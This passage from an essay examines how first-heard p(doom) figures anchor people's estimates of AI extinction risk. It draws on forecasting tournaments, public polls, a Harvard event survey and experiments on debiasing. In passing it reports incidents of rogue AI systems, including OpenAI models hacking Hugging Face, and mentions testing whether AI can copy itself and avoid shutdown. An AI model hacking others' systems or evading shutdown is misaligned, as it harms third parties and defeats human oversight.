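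No known experiment has given newcomers contradictory p(doom) figures. In the test of whether researchers anchor on an initial study, participants gave the most weight to the last result, but they knew how large each study was. Newcomers rarely have such clear reasons to trust one expert over another.

### The weight people give to advice

Once a newcomer has a p(doom), every new estimate they hear works like advice. Advice-taking experiments measure its influence as a weight:

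weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. People usually move less than halfway from their own first estimate to the adviser's. This can be sensible when they know things the adviser doesn't, but it is harder to justify for a newcomer whose own estimate came from one podcast.

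Even a low weight would gradually remove the influence of a first estimate if people kept revising. Suppose one newcomer starts at 60% and another at 5%, and both give a weight of 0.3 to a survey median of 10%:

60% + 0.3 × (10% − 60%) = 45%

5% + 0.3 × (10% − 5%) = 6.5%

The gap between them falls from 55 points to 38.5, or 70% of its original size. Each further estimate that both hear cuts the remaining gap by 30%, whatever the estimate is. After five estimates the gap is about 9 points, and after ten it is under 2. The weight of 0.3 is only illustrative, but any constant weight above zero eventually brings the two newcomers together. The first number would matter permanently only if people stopped revising, heard different advice from one another, or gave less and less weight to each new estimate.

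People might also reject advice that is far from their own view. Dowd tested whether people's final answers depend on how close the outside figure is to their own estimate, as well as on the source's credibility. If people discount distant figures, a newcomer at 60% may take Amodei's 25% seriously and dismiss LeCun's 0.01%. Someone at 1% would do the opposite, so the two could hear the same experts without getting much closer to each other.

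Advice can fade too. Yoon and Fong cite an experiment by Huang, Kendrick and Yu in which participants held on to other people's opinions for no more than three days. In another, by Izuma and Adolphs, learning about a peer group's decisions still affected people's preferences after four months. The studies dealt with different kinds of judgement, so it isn't clear which is the better guide to estimates of AI risk. If corrections fade within days and first numbers don't, a newcomer who lowered their estimate from 60% to 45% after hearing a survey median could be back near 60% by the following week.

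### Forecasters who argued about AI for months

The longest records of people arguing over p(doom) come from forecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 and offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

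The median estimate for extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3% among the experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among the superforecasters. These falls don't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind, because 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and a median can fall when people with high estimates leave. If the experts had been persuading the superforecasters, the superforecasters' median would have risen.

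Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the tournament's design for some of the deadlock. One said he had often changed his mind in conversation but doubted he had ever done so in a comment thread, where people reply at different times. Another said he had waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten his reasoning by the time it came. His team had about a dozen people, most of them identified only by anonymous usernames. Others suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn.

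In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and much more discussion. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The concerned participants were all experts. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources.

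Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The institute called this an adversarial collaboration, because the opposing sides worked together to find out why they disagreed. It asked them for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and their medians barely moved:

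| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap narrowed by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The ratio of the concerned group's median to the sceptics' median fell from 250 to 167. Many participants said their changes did not come from arguments they had heard during the project. Some movement towards the middle was likely even without persuasion, because the institute had chosen people with extreme views, and people who give unusually high or low answers tend to give slightly more moderate ones when asked again.

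Each side could summarise the other's case well, during the project and in surveys afterwards, so the participants had not simply misunderstood each other. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the version published in *Risk Analysis*, presents the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

### Why the forecasters stayed apart

Anchoring could explain some of this stability. Anyone with a firm view on AI risk in 2023 had probably heard other people's estimates years earlier, and selective accessibility suggests those numbers would have drawn their attention to particular facts. But the institute did not assign anyone a first number, and its study began after people had formed their views, so it can't show where those views came from.

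Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a related explanation for why the tournament changed so few minds. They argue that four months of discussion should have changed more if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. Participants may instead have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially about distant events, where they were unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In support, they found that people who were very worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. The same people overestimated other participants' long-term forecasts of AI risk.

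People could have made that overestimate because they had mostly heard high p(doom) figures, or because they assumed that others think as they do. A search for confirming evidence can start from a general outlook or loyalty to a group just as easily as from a number.

In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. This suggests that something broader than an AI number influenced their answers, since hearing a high p(doom) for AI would not obviously make somebody more worried about nuclear war. A general tendency to see the world as dangerous would explain the pattern, as would a habit of using large percentages for every unlikely event.

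The two sides in the adversarial collaboration were closer on some related questions than on p(doom). The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included disasters such as a major fall in population or wellbeing, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned participants.

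The two groups disagreed largely about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. Each side could defend its reasons, which makes it less likely that they were just repeating numbers. But people can also collect reasons for a number after adopting it, so the reasons don't rule out an earlier anchor.

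Estimates that held steady under debate could still change in response to events. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would revise their estimates if researchers demonstrated dangerous abilities in real AI systems. One of the best questions the two sides identified was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Yet the institute expected the answer to one of its top questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

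Newcomers may change their estimates much more readily than these participants, who had spent years on AI or on forecasting. The audience at a public event at Harvard, whom researchers surveyed before and after, is a closer comparison to newcomers. Newcomers also differ from the people in the delayed price experiments, who never saw their random number again after the first session. A subscriber to the podcast may hear 95% every week, and friends who share that view will repeat it.

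For both the sceptical and the concerned forecasters, learning whether their own peers had changed their minds was among the most informative evidence they could get. They seem to have known how much other people mattered. If newcomers are similar, an estimate could last for years because everyone around them still holds it, even after the effect of the first number has faded.

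## What has been observed among people new to AI risk

Nobody knows how many newcomers to AI risk hear the same figure, such as 95%, from both their podcast and their friends. No known poll records where people first heard that AI might cause human extinction, or what probability they heard with it. Researchers have instead measured how many people think of the risk unprompted, and how estimates change just after people hear a case for concern.

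### Which figure comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for action on existential risks, has repeatedly asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who named AI without prompting was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. If the last two surveys each had 300 respondents, the latest rise of 10 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points. The Observatory warns that some people don't take its questions seriously and thinks the 34% means little on its own.

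Taken at face value, these figures suggest that about three in ten of the Americans who now name AI have started doing so since December 2025. The Observatory suspects the causes were faster AI progress and a summer of widely covered incidents with rogue AI systems. People who began to worry for those reasons may have first heard about an event, such as OpenAI's models hacking the company Hugging Face in July, and only later heard a probability.

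Whether someone names AI is also only a rough guide to what they have heard. A person who knows Yudkowsky's figure may still list nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid rather than AI. The survey counts "robots" as AI, so someone who has only seen films about robots can be classed as aware.

In September 2026, news readers were more likely to see a mid-range figure than an extreme one. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gave Hubinger's estimate in the headline and its ten-year time frame in the first sentence. Hindustan Times' *We really believe AI could kill all humans* left the number out of the headline and quoted Hubinger as saying that present models pose a low risk and that he is worried about superintelligence. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed the figure to the wrong person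 and shortened the time frame, although the article's list of key points has both right.

All three articles left readers with a number near 10%, which is also the latest median among AI researchers, though the researchers were answering a broader question. A newcomer who began with that week's news therefore started near 10% rather than at a pessimist's 95%. Anyone who began with Yudkowsky and Soares's book heard the pessimists' view first, but nobody has counted how many people started with the news and how many with the book.

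Others may have first heard a warning that gave no probability. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement was the most successful attempt to draw public and media attention to AI's existential risks. The statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That comparison gives readers a rough idea of how seriously to take the risk, but no percentage to anchor on.

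From 13 to 15 September, days after Hubinger's estimate made headlines, the research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The 17% were probably not just repeating Hubinger's estimate, which was lower than "almost certainly" implies. They may have heard higher figures elsewhere, or chosen the strongest answer to show how worried they were.

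News reports of the poll could be some people's first information about AI risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports in its subheading that about two-thirds of respondents warn of "moderate risk". Only 26% chose that answer, and the total approaches two-thirds only when it includes people who chose the two stronger answers.

In an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, described in Travis M.'s *Study Report*, only one person claimed to know nothing about AI. How much respondents thought they knew had almost no correlation (−0.06) with their average concern about 16 possible problems, from misinformation to superintelligence. Respondents reported their knowledge of AI in general, so many could still have been new to arguments about catastrophe.

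### One article, video or argument

The Existential Risk Observatory has also tested how one article or video changes people's estimates. In its first study, with data from December 2022, it asked 500 American and Dutch residents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Each person then read an article or watched a video and answered again. The mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to its *Paper Summary*. Videos raised estimates more than articles did.

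Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes a second round in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven media items. The mean estimate rose after every item. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* raised it the most, by about 11 percentage points, while one by Barten and Yampolskiy in the same magazine raised it by about 4. Yampolskiy's p(doom) is at least as high as Yudkowsky's, so a writer's own estimate may be a poor guide to how much an article changes its readers' estimates.

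Only 50 people saw each item, though, and the median moved much less for some items, including the one by Barten and Yampolskiy. The Observatory had no comparison group that read about something unrelated, so part of each rise might come from asking people about the same alarming subject twice. It also didn't check whether the changes lasted.

Wilson reports a similar result from a small pilot study. After reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, 52% of participants became moderately or much more worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

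A series of informal polls produced much smaller changes. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* covers four rounds in 2024, with about 570 Americans in total. Participants gave their p(doom), read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave their p(doom) again. In the main round of 500 people, 65% didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

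One of the eleven arguments was a control, a prediction that AI would contribute substantially to music production. People found it the third most compelling, and it raised p(doom) more than two of the arguments about danger did. Much of the change in p(doom) in these polls was therefore probably noise.

The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. Participants tended to lower their estimates after reading that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. A likely reason, pointed out by a commenter on the LessWrong version of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, is that most people started above 5% and moved down towards the experts' figure. The average starting estimate in the polls was 24% and the median was 11%.

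This could be anchoring, sensible learning from experts, or chance. If the 500 people were split evenly among the eleven arguments, only about 45 read the expert argument, and one argument had to come last. Even so, the result suggests that advocates who quote "5%" to alarm people might reassure anyone whose own estimate is higher. The same reader wanted to see the test repeated with individual experts' figures, such as Hinton's, and with LeCun's for comparison, but no one is known to have done this.

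Counterarguments had a clearer effect. In the first round, AI Impacts printed them below each argument, and 21 people lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to move up or down, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 80 tries. In later rounds without counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. The counterarguments came last and nobody answered them, so the first-round drop could be a recency effect as well as a response to their content. One commenter suggested adding a reply below each counterargument to see whether estimates would then rise.

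### A book event at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is a study of newcomers to AI risk who attended an event at Harvard in March 2026. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, wrote it with Nate Soares, who was the speaker and is one of the best-known pessimists about AI. Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety, and Soares replied. One objection was that language models might be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

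About 180 people attended the event. Of these, 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 answered one afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across the two surveys. Half of the 89 worked outside academia, and only four were undergraduates.

The main question was the one AI Impacts had asked AI researchers about extinction or permanent disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. Kestin and Soares calculated averages using the midpoint of each chosen range.

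Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. Afterwards the median was in the 60–80% range and the mean was 56.9%. The size of the change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior exposure | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
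| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The one remaining person had heard nothing about the subject. This person must have moved up too, because 29 people moved up and the percentages in the table account for only 28 of them.

Among the 15 people with a little exposure, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. If each of the nine had been equally likely to move in either direction, the probability that all would move up is:

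(1/2)^9 = 1/512 ≈ 0.002

So chance probably doesn't explain the direction of the shifts. The mean shift was 12 points across all 15 people, or about 20 points among the nine who moved, which is the distance between neighbouring ranges in the middle of the scale. The true shifts could be smaller or larger, because someone who went from 59% to 61% would also count as moving 20 points.

The result for experts is much weaker. Only two of the ten changed their estimates. Both lowered them, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time if each was equally likely to go up or down.

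Average confidence among all 89 people also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 ("pure guess") to 5 ("firm, unchangeable view"). The 15 people with a little exposure gained 0.80 points, more than any other group. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and interpret this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. But thinking hard about an anchor can also raise confidence, so either learning or anchoring could explain this pattern.

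### What moved the Harvard audience

Kestin and Soares had no control group. Some people might have raised their estimates because they had spent an hour thinking about extinction, or because they felt pressure to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. If they had also surveyed the audience of another science talk twice, they could have estimated how much answers change between surveys without Soares's talk.

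The survey also came too late to capture the audience's first impression. People had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they had read a claim of near-certain extinction before answering. Before the talk, those with little exposure to AI risk gave estimates of around 50%, similar to everyone else's. Also before the talk, 93% of the matched respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

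The answer ranges may have contributed to the high starting point. The median respondent chose the fourth of seven options, the middle one, which someone with no strong view might choose. Only two of the options covered probabilities below 20%. In the AI Impacts polls, people who chose from buttons that included "under 1%" and "1–5%" gave lower estimates than people who typed a number or used a slider. Offering more low ranges at Harvard might have lowered the median even if respondents' views about AI were the same.

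The answers also assume that companies proceed unimpeded. As with Williams's conditional 70%, people's overall p(doom) could be much lower than their answers, so the median after the event can't be compared directly with AI researchers' medians.

Ordinary learning would explain newcomers' larger shifts, since people who have already heard an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior exposure only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand, and those who hadn't might have overestimated it. That could make the difference between newcomers and experts look larger than it was.

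About half the audience is missing from the matched results. Forty people answered only the first survey and 24 only the second. If those who found Soares unconvincing were less likely to fill in the second survey, the measured average shift is too high. There was no later survey, so nobody knows where the newcomers' estimates settled a week or a month afterwards.

Even a perfect version of this survey could not measure anchoring, because everyone heard the same talk. Soares usually avoids giving percentages in public, and his arguments alone can make an audience more worried. To isolate the effect of a number, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear the same talk with or without a p(doom).

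Counterarguments lowered newcomers' estimates on average in the first AI Impacts poll, but not at Harvard. The audiences were very different, but so was the order of the arguments. Soares could answer each objection at Harvard, while participants in the poll finished by reading an unanswered case against worrying. If replies explain the difference, the same objections could raise or lower a newcomer's p(doom) depending on who speaks last.

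### People who published a new estimate

Some people explain in public why they changed their p(doom). Their accounts show that estimates can change a lot in either direction, but not how often this happens, since people whose estimates never change have little reason to write about it. The accounts are also unreliable evidence of what caused the changes, since bloggers may not notice an anchor's influence on them, as the estate agents in Tucson seem not to have.

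In June 2025, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum published a p(doom) of about 3% after debating Liron Shapira, a podcaster who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within our lifetimes at roughly 50%. The blogger had followed the subject for about a year and began with a range of 1–5% in mind. The blogger estimated the likelihood of several claims, each of which would rule out catastrophe if true, and arrived at a p(doom) of 37.5%. The blogger then multiplied this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments seemed unworried too.

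37.5% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 3.4%

The answer fell in the middle of the blogger's starting range. The blogger warned readers to distrust anyone who collects evidence for what they already believe, and one reader guessed that the discounts might have been different if the first calculation had come out lower. The result would fit selective accessibility, in which a low anchor brings reassuring considerations to mind, but it would fit equally well if the blogger had good reasons for 1–5% all along and wrote them down.

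A year later the same blogger's estimate was 17.4%. The figure before discounts had risen only to 42.2%, so the old method would have given 3.8%. Nearly all of the increase came from dropping the discounts and instead averaging the 42.2% with the superforecasters' median of 0.88%, which got a weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.2% ≈ 17.4%

The blogger called the weight largely arbitrary and said a logarithmic average was also possible. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights gives about 4.9%, within the original range of 1–5%. The blogger did move away from a low first estimate, but only by choosing one of two reasonable ways to combine the same numbers.

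Estimates can also fall for a reason as ordinary as a clearer definition of doom. Before giving a number in *Why Do AI Researchers Rate the Probability of Doom So Low?* (2022), Aorou had already seen both a survey of researchers with a figure below 10% and Yudkowsky's view that doom is more likely than not. Aorou described how their mind kept "flinching away from coming up with a number", but leaned towards Yudkowsky and settled on 80%. The estimate later fell to 20–40% when Aorou separated human extinction from outcomes that would merely be bad.

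A mathematician and computer scientist who had once believed in AI risk decided that the belief had come mostly from biased thinking. They had described software as if it were a person, and they had wanted their work to have cosmic importance. They also blamed anchoring. They thought that people who discuss existential risk write the size of the future in powers of ten but probabilities as percentages, which makes an extremely small probability feel absurd, and that people then overestimate unlikely risks because they are used to seeing numbers that are too large.

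After rejecting those numbers, the writer suggested that the probability of AI safety work being effective might be below 10^−50, roughly the chance of picking one particular atom at random from all the atoms in the Earth. Apparently, a person can recognise and reject an anchor and still end up with a figure that is at least as hard to justify.

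## Tests of exercises meant to weaken a first number

A newcomer who suspects that a podcast guest's 95% estimate is still influencing them could try to ignore it, think of reasons why it may be wrong, compare it with another number, talk to friends, or take a course in judgement. Psychologists have tested most of these methods on estimates of other quantities, from car prices to election results, but no known experiment has tested any of them on p(doom).

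An exercise weakens an anchor only if it brings the estimates of people who heard different first numbers closer together. Lowering everyone's estimate by 20 points might reassure someone who had heard 95%, but that person's estimate would still be just as far from the estimate of someone who had heard 5%.

### Warnings and prizes

*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) found no sign that a prize for accuracy changed the effect of an anchor. In the experiment, 58 students at the University of Virginia had a chance to win dinner for two. Some first compared a number on a sticky note with the number of doctors in the local phone book, and then all the students estimated how many doctors it listed. The note raised estimates whether the prize depended on this question or on one about varieties of rice.

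Students who could win the prize for their answer about doctors thought the note had influenced them less than it influenced other people, but their estimates did not support this. A sample of 58 could miss a modest benefit from the prize, but payment also made little or no difference in the much larger anchoring metastudy.

Wilson and colleagues also tested warnings on 408 students. The seven warnings differed in how much they explained and in whether students read them before the anchor, after it, or after giving a first estimate. Every group that saw the anchor gave higher estimates than the group that didn't, and no warned group gave significantly lower estimates than the group that saw the anchor without a warning.

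The warnings had some effect, and students apparently corrected in whichever direction the warning suggested. One group averaged 745 doctors before reading the warning, then lowered their estimates, but not enough to remove the anchor's influence (students who saw no anchor averaged 219). Three groups that read the correct warning before comparing the anchor with the number of doctors averaged between 487 and 539. Another group, wrongly warned that a large number would make them guess too low, averaged 641.

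People who are warned about a first number still don't know how far to correct for it. A newcomer who first heard 95%, knows it came from an extreme pessimist, and now says 60% may be right to subtract something, but has no way to tell whether to subtract 5 points or 50.

### Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite means listing reasons why an anchor may be wrong before giving an estimate. If selective accessibility explains anchoring, listing these reasons should bring to mind facts that don't fit the anchor, even if the person doesn't know how much the anchor influenced them.

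In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested such an exercise on 60 German car mechanics and dealers at their workplaces. A researcher brought a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some of the experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and others 5,000 marks, then asked whether that was too high or too low. Half of the experts valued the car straight away. The researcher told the other half that a friend had called the price too high (or too low), asked for arguments against the price, and then asked for a valuation.

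Experts who valued the car straight away gave averages of 3,563 marks after the high price and 2,520 after the low one. Those who first argued against the price gave 3,130 and 2,783. Dividing by the 2,200 marks between the two anchors gives an index based on means:

without objections: 1,043 / 2,200 ≈ 0.47

with objections: 347 / 2,200 ≈ 0.16

This result is hard to interpret because the experts who were asked for objections were also told that the friend thought 5,000 marks was too much. That opinion alone might have lowered their valuations. Among experts who heard the high price, those who thought of more objections tended to give lower valuations. This suggests that the objections themselves mattered, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance.

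Two other experiments used the probability of a future event, which is closer to p(doom). In the first, as Mussweiler and Strack recount, Chapman and Johnson asked people whether the chance of a Republican winning the next US presidential election was above or below the last two digits of their social security number. The digits influenced people who then listed a reason consistent with the digits and people who listed no reason, but had no significant influence on people who listed a reason against the digits.

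The second was Mussweiler and Strack's own follow-up with 31 students. Each student considered two political events, Helmut Kohl winning the next German election and Oskar Lafontaine becoming a candidate for it. They compared the chance of one with 80% and the chance of the other with 20%, and were free to assume nothing from these numbers, which the instructions described as random. Some then listed three reasons why each event would happen, some listed three reasons why it wouldn't, and the rest listed none. The table gives their average estimates in standard deviations above or below the typical answer:

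| Anchor | No reasons | Reasons why it would happen | Reasons why it wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.37 | +0.89 | −0.26 |
| 20% | −0.39 | +0.12 | −0.67 |
| Gap | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

Listing reasons moved estimates up or down, but it did not significantly change the gap between estimates under the two anchors. The gap looks smaller in the last column, but with about ten students in each group, this could easily be chance.

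People who consider the opposite would argue against whichever number they saw. In the table, that means listing reasons against the event after seeing 80% (−0.26) and reasons for it after seeing 20% (+0.12). The students who had seen the higher number gave the lower estimates, so on average the exercise overcorrected. The groups are too small to show that this would happen again. But estimates differed by about 0.97 standard deviations between students who listed reasons for the event and those who listed reasons against it, compared with only 0.65 between the two anchors, so the exercise can have a larger effect than the anchor it is meant to correct.

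Someone who hears 95% and then lists reasons why it is too high will probably lower their estimate, and would probably have done so even if 95% had never influenced them. Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge that listing such reasons can distort an accurate judgement when people correct for an influence that doesn't exist.

Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, in *Designing to Debias*, ran a much larger test in 2020 with 1,221 British public managers and employees. One scenario asked for the maximum number of days that staff should take to answer a citizen's email, and the other asked for an employee's performance rating out of 100. Half of the participants first gave two reasons why the anchor was too high or too low. This reduced the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups in both scenarios:

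days to answer an email: from 20.0 to 13.8, a fall of 31%

performance rating: from 18.6 to 9.8, a fall of 47%

For the car experts, the equivalent fall was 67%. The benefit has thus appeared again in a far larger sample, though it was smaller there, and the anchor kept some influence in every case. The preregistered experiment in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also found that debiasing reduced anchoring. People in these experiments gave their estimates soon after hearing the anchor, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts or whether objections help against a number heard months earlier.

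Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for only two reasons because longer lists can backfire. They cite an experiment on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was predictable. In that experiment, listing two reasons reduced the bias, but listing ten did not. People who struggle to find a tenth objection may conclude that the number was right. When the researchers tried out their own scenarios on six people, the third reason took noticeably longer to come up with than the first two.

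Participants in the existing experiments were told whether the anchor was too high or too low. Nobody can honestly tell a newcomer that about 95% or 0.01%, so a fair version of the exercise for p(doom) has to include reasons in both directions. The experiments did not test a two-sided list.

### Opposite numbers and other people

In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous suggests countering an extreme first number by thinking of a second one that is equally extreme in the opposite direction. For example, before valuing a house that seems grossly overpriced, a buyer might imagine how it would look if the asking price had been surprisingly low. Plous also recommends considering several anchors before settling on an estimate. He reports no test of either suggestion.

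The low number that is as extreme as 95% depends on the starting point. Measured from even odds, it is 5%. But a newcomer who would have said 10% without an anchor should measure from 10%. In log-odds, 10% is about −2.20 and 95% is about 2.94, a difference of 5.14. Going the same distance below 10% gives −7.34, or about 0.07% (1 in 1,500). Someone who tries Plous's method could therefore reasonably use either 5% or 0.07%, and the choice might affect the result.

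Weak evidence suggests that a second number reduces the influence of the first. In another of Wilson and colleagues' experiments, students copied out five pages of numbers and answered several questions about health. The numbers raised their answers to the first question, about cancer, but had no significant effect on the later ones. By then, students may have had their own cancer estimate in mind as an alternative to the copied numbers. The copied numbers may also have suited the cancer question better. Incidental anchors like these tend to have weak effects, so the lack of a significant effect on later answers is not very surprising.

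Other information without numbers doesn't seem to help. In *The Magic of Figures*, Spiwoks and Gubaydullina (2020) asked 182 business students whether the German stock index would end the year above or below either 2,000 or 25,000 points. Half of the students then made their forecasts immediately. The others first heard six pieces of unrelated information, chosen to contain no figures, and answered questions about them. They remembered little of this information, but the anchor's influence was almost the same in both groups, with an index of 0.84 for immediate forecasts and 0.83 for delayed ones. By analogy, a newcomer who reads a great deal about AI but sees no other p(doom) may remain as anchored as before.

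The size of the effect is a reason for caution. The index stood at just over 13,000 points about five weeks before the end of the year, yet students who considered 25,000 forecast about 23,000 on average. Many of them probably didn't know the current level and took the question as a hint.

Spiwoks and Gubaydullina cite a 2017 study by Meub and Proeger as evidence that group decisions can reduce anchoring. Combining separate estimates can also improve accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares answers from its 2022 tournament with later outcomes and finds that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

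Taking the median of several people's estimates cancels their errors only if those errors differ. Suppose five friends would have put p(doom) at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 40%, but hearing the same podcast raises each estimate by 20 points. Their median also rises by 20 points, from 15% to 35%. Asking friends is more useful if they first heard about AI risk from somewhere else.

### Training

A course could teach people to deal with anchors in general instead of one at a time. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people watch a video of about 30 minutes or play a computer game for about an hour. In one of their two experiments, the training covered anchoring, along with the biases of judging probability by resemblance to a typical case and assuming that other people think as we do. The video explained these biases and suggested ways to reduce them, such as considering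 alternative anchors. The game also led players to make biased decisions, then showed them how biased those decisions were and let them practise.

The researchers tested people before the training, immediately afterwards, and again 8 or 12 weeks later. Cass Business School's *Video Games That Can Improve Your Decision Making in a Single Visit* gives the results for the experiment that included anchoring. The game reduced bias by 32% immediately after training and by 24% at the later test, while the video reduced it by 25% and then 19%. About three-quarters of the immediate benefit therefore remained after two or three months, which is the best evidence that any of these remedies lasts.

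These percentages combine three biases, so the reduction in anchoring alone could be larger or smaller. The training also came before the anchors in the later tests. It may help people resist the next number they hear, but a newcomer who has already absorbed a 95% estimate from a podcast needs help undoing its influence.

The other major test of training measured accuracy. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four forecasting tournaments held between 2011 and 2015 and funded by the US intelligence community. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a course of less than an hour or to no training, then asked them to forecast events such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

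The researchers scored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. For a question with two possible outcomes, someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores:

(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18

Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. According to the study's summary, the course improved scores by 6 to 11% each year, though the detailed results include 12% for the second year. The benefit appeared in all four tournaments and was still present at the end of each, about nine months after the tournament began. The researchers changed the course from year to year, so the later tests were not exact replications.

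The training improved accuracy, but only slightly. In the first year, forecasters without training scored 0.42 on average, and those who took the course in probability scored 0.38 (lower is better). On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster would get those scores by always giving the correct answer a probability of 54% and 56%, respectively. If a first p(doom) shifted later estimates by 20 or 30 percentage points, that effect would be far larger than this two-point difference. The study didn't measure anchoring, so it can't show how much of the gain came from resisting it.

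In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used, and those who ticked "comparison classes" (groups of similar past cases) had the best average scores. Chang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At the time, 8 of 194 countries had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them, so an analyst who knew nothing else about a country might start from about 4%. The forecasters chose their own questions and principles, so they may have used comparison classes mainly on easier questions.

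Narayanan and Kapoor point out that extinction by AI has no obvious comparison class, so the most useful part of the course, using comparison classes, is the hardest to apply to p(doom).

### A re-anchoring exercise

A newcomer could combine the more promising methods into one re-anchoring exercise:

1. Write down the present p(doom), the first figure remembered, and who gave it.
2. Choose one outcome and one date, such as human extinction caused by AI before 2100, and restate the present estimate for that event.
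3. List two reasons why the first figure may be too high and two reasons why it may be too low.
4. Decide whether the probability is above or below 1%, then estimate it. On another day, do the same starting from 95%. Toss a coin to decide which start comes first.
5. Compare both answers with a dated range of estimates from several groups.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 after a few weeks, with the two starts in the opposite order.

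No known study has tested this combination. The third step has the most support, although the experiments behind it used one-sided lists. The fourth step adapts Plous's untested advice, and its starting numbers are close to the 1% and 90% in his nuclear war surveys. Asking twice also has some support, since Chang and colleagues cite research in which answering the same question again pushed people to re-examine their first answer.

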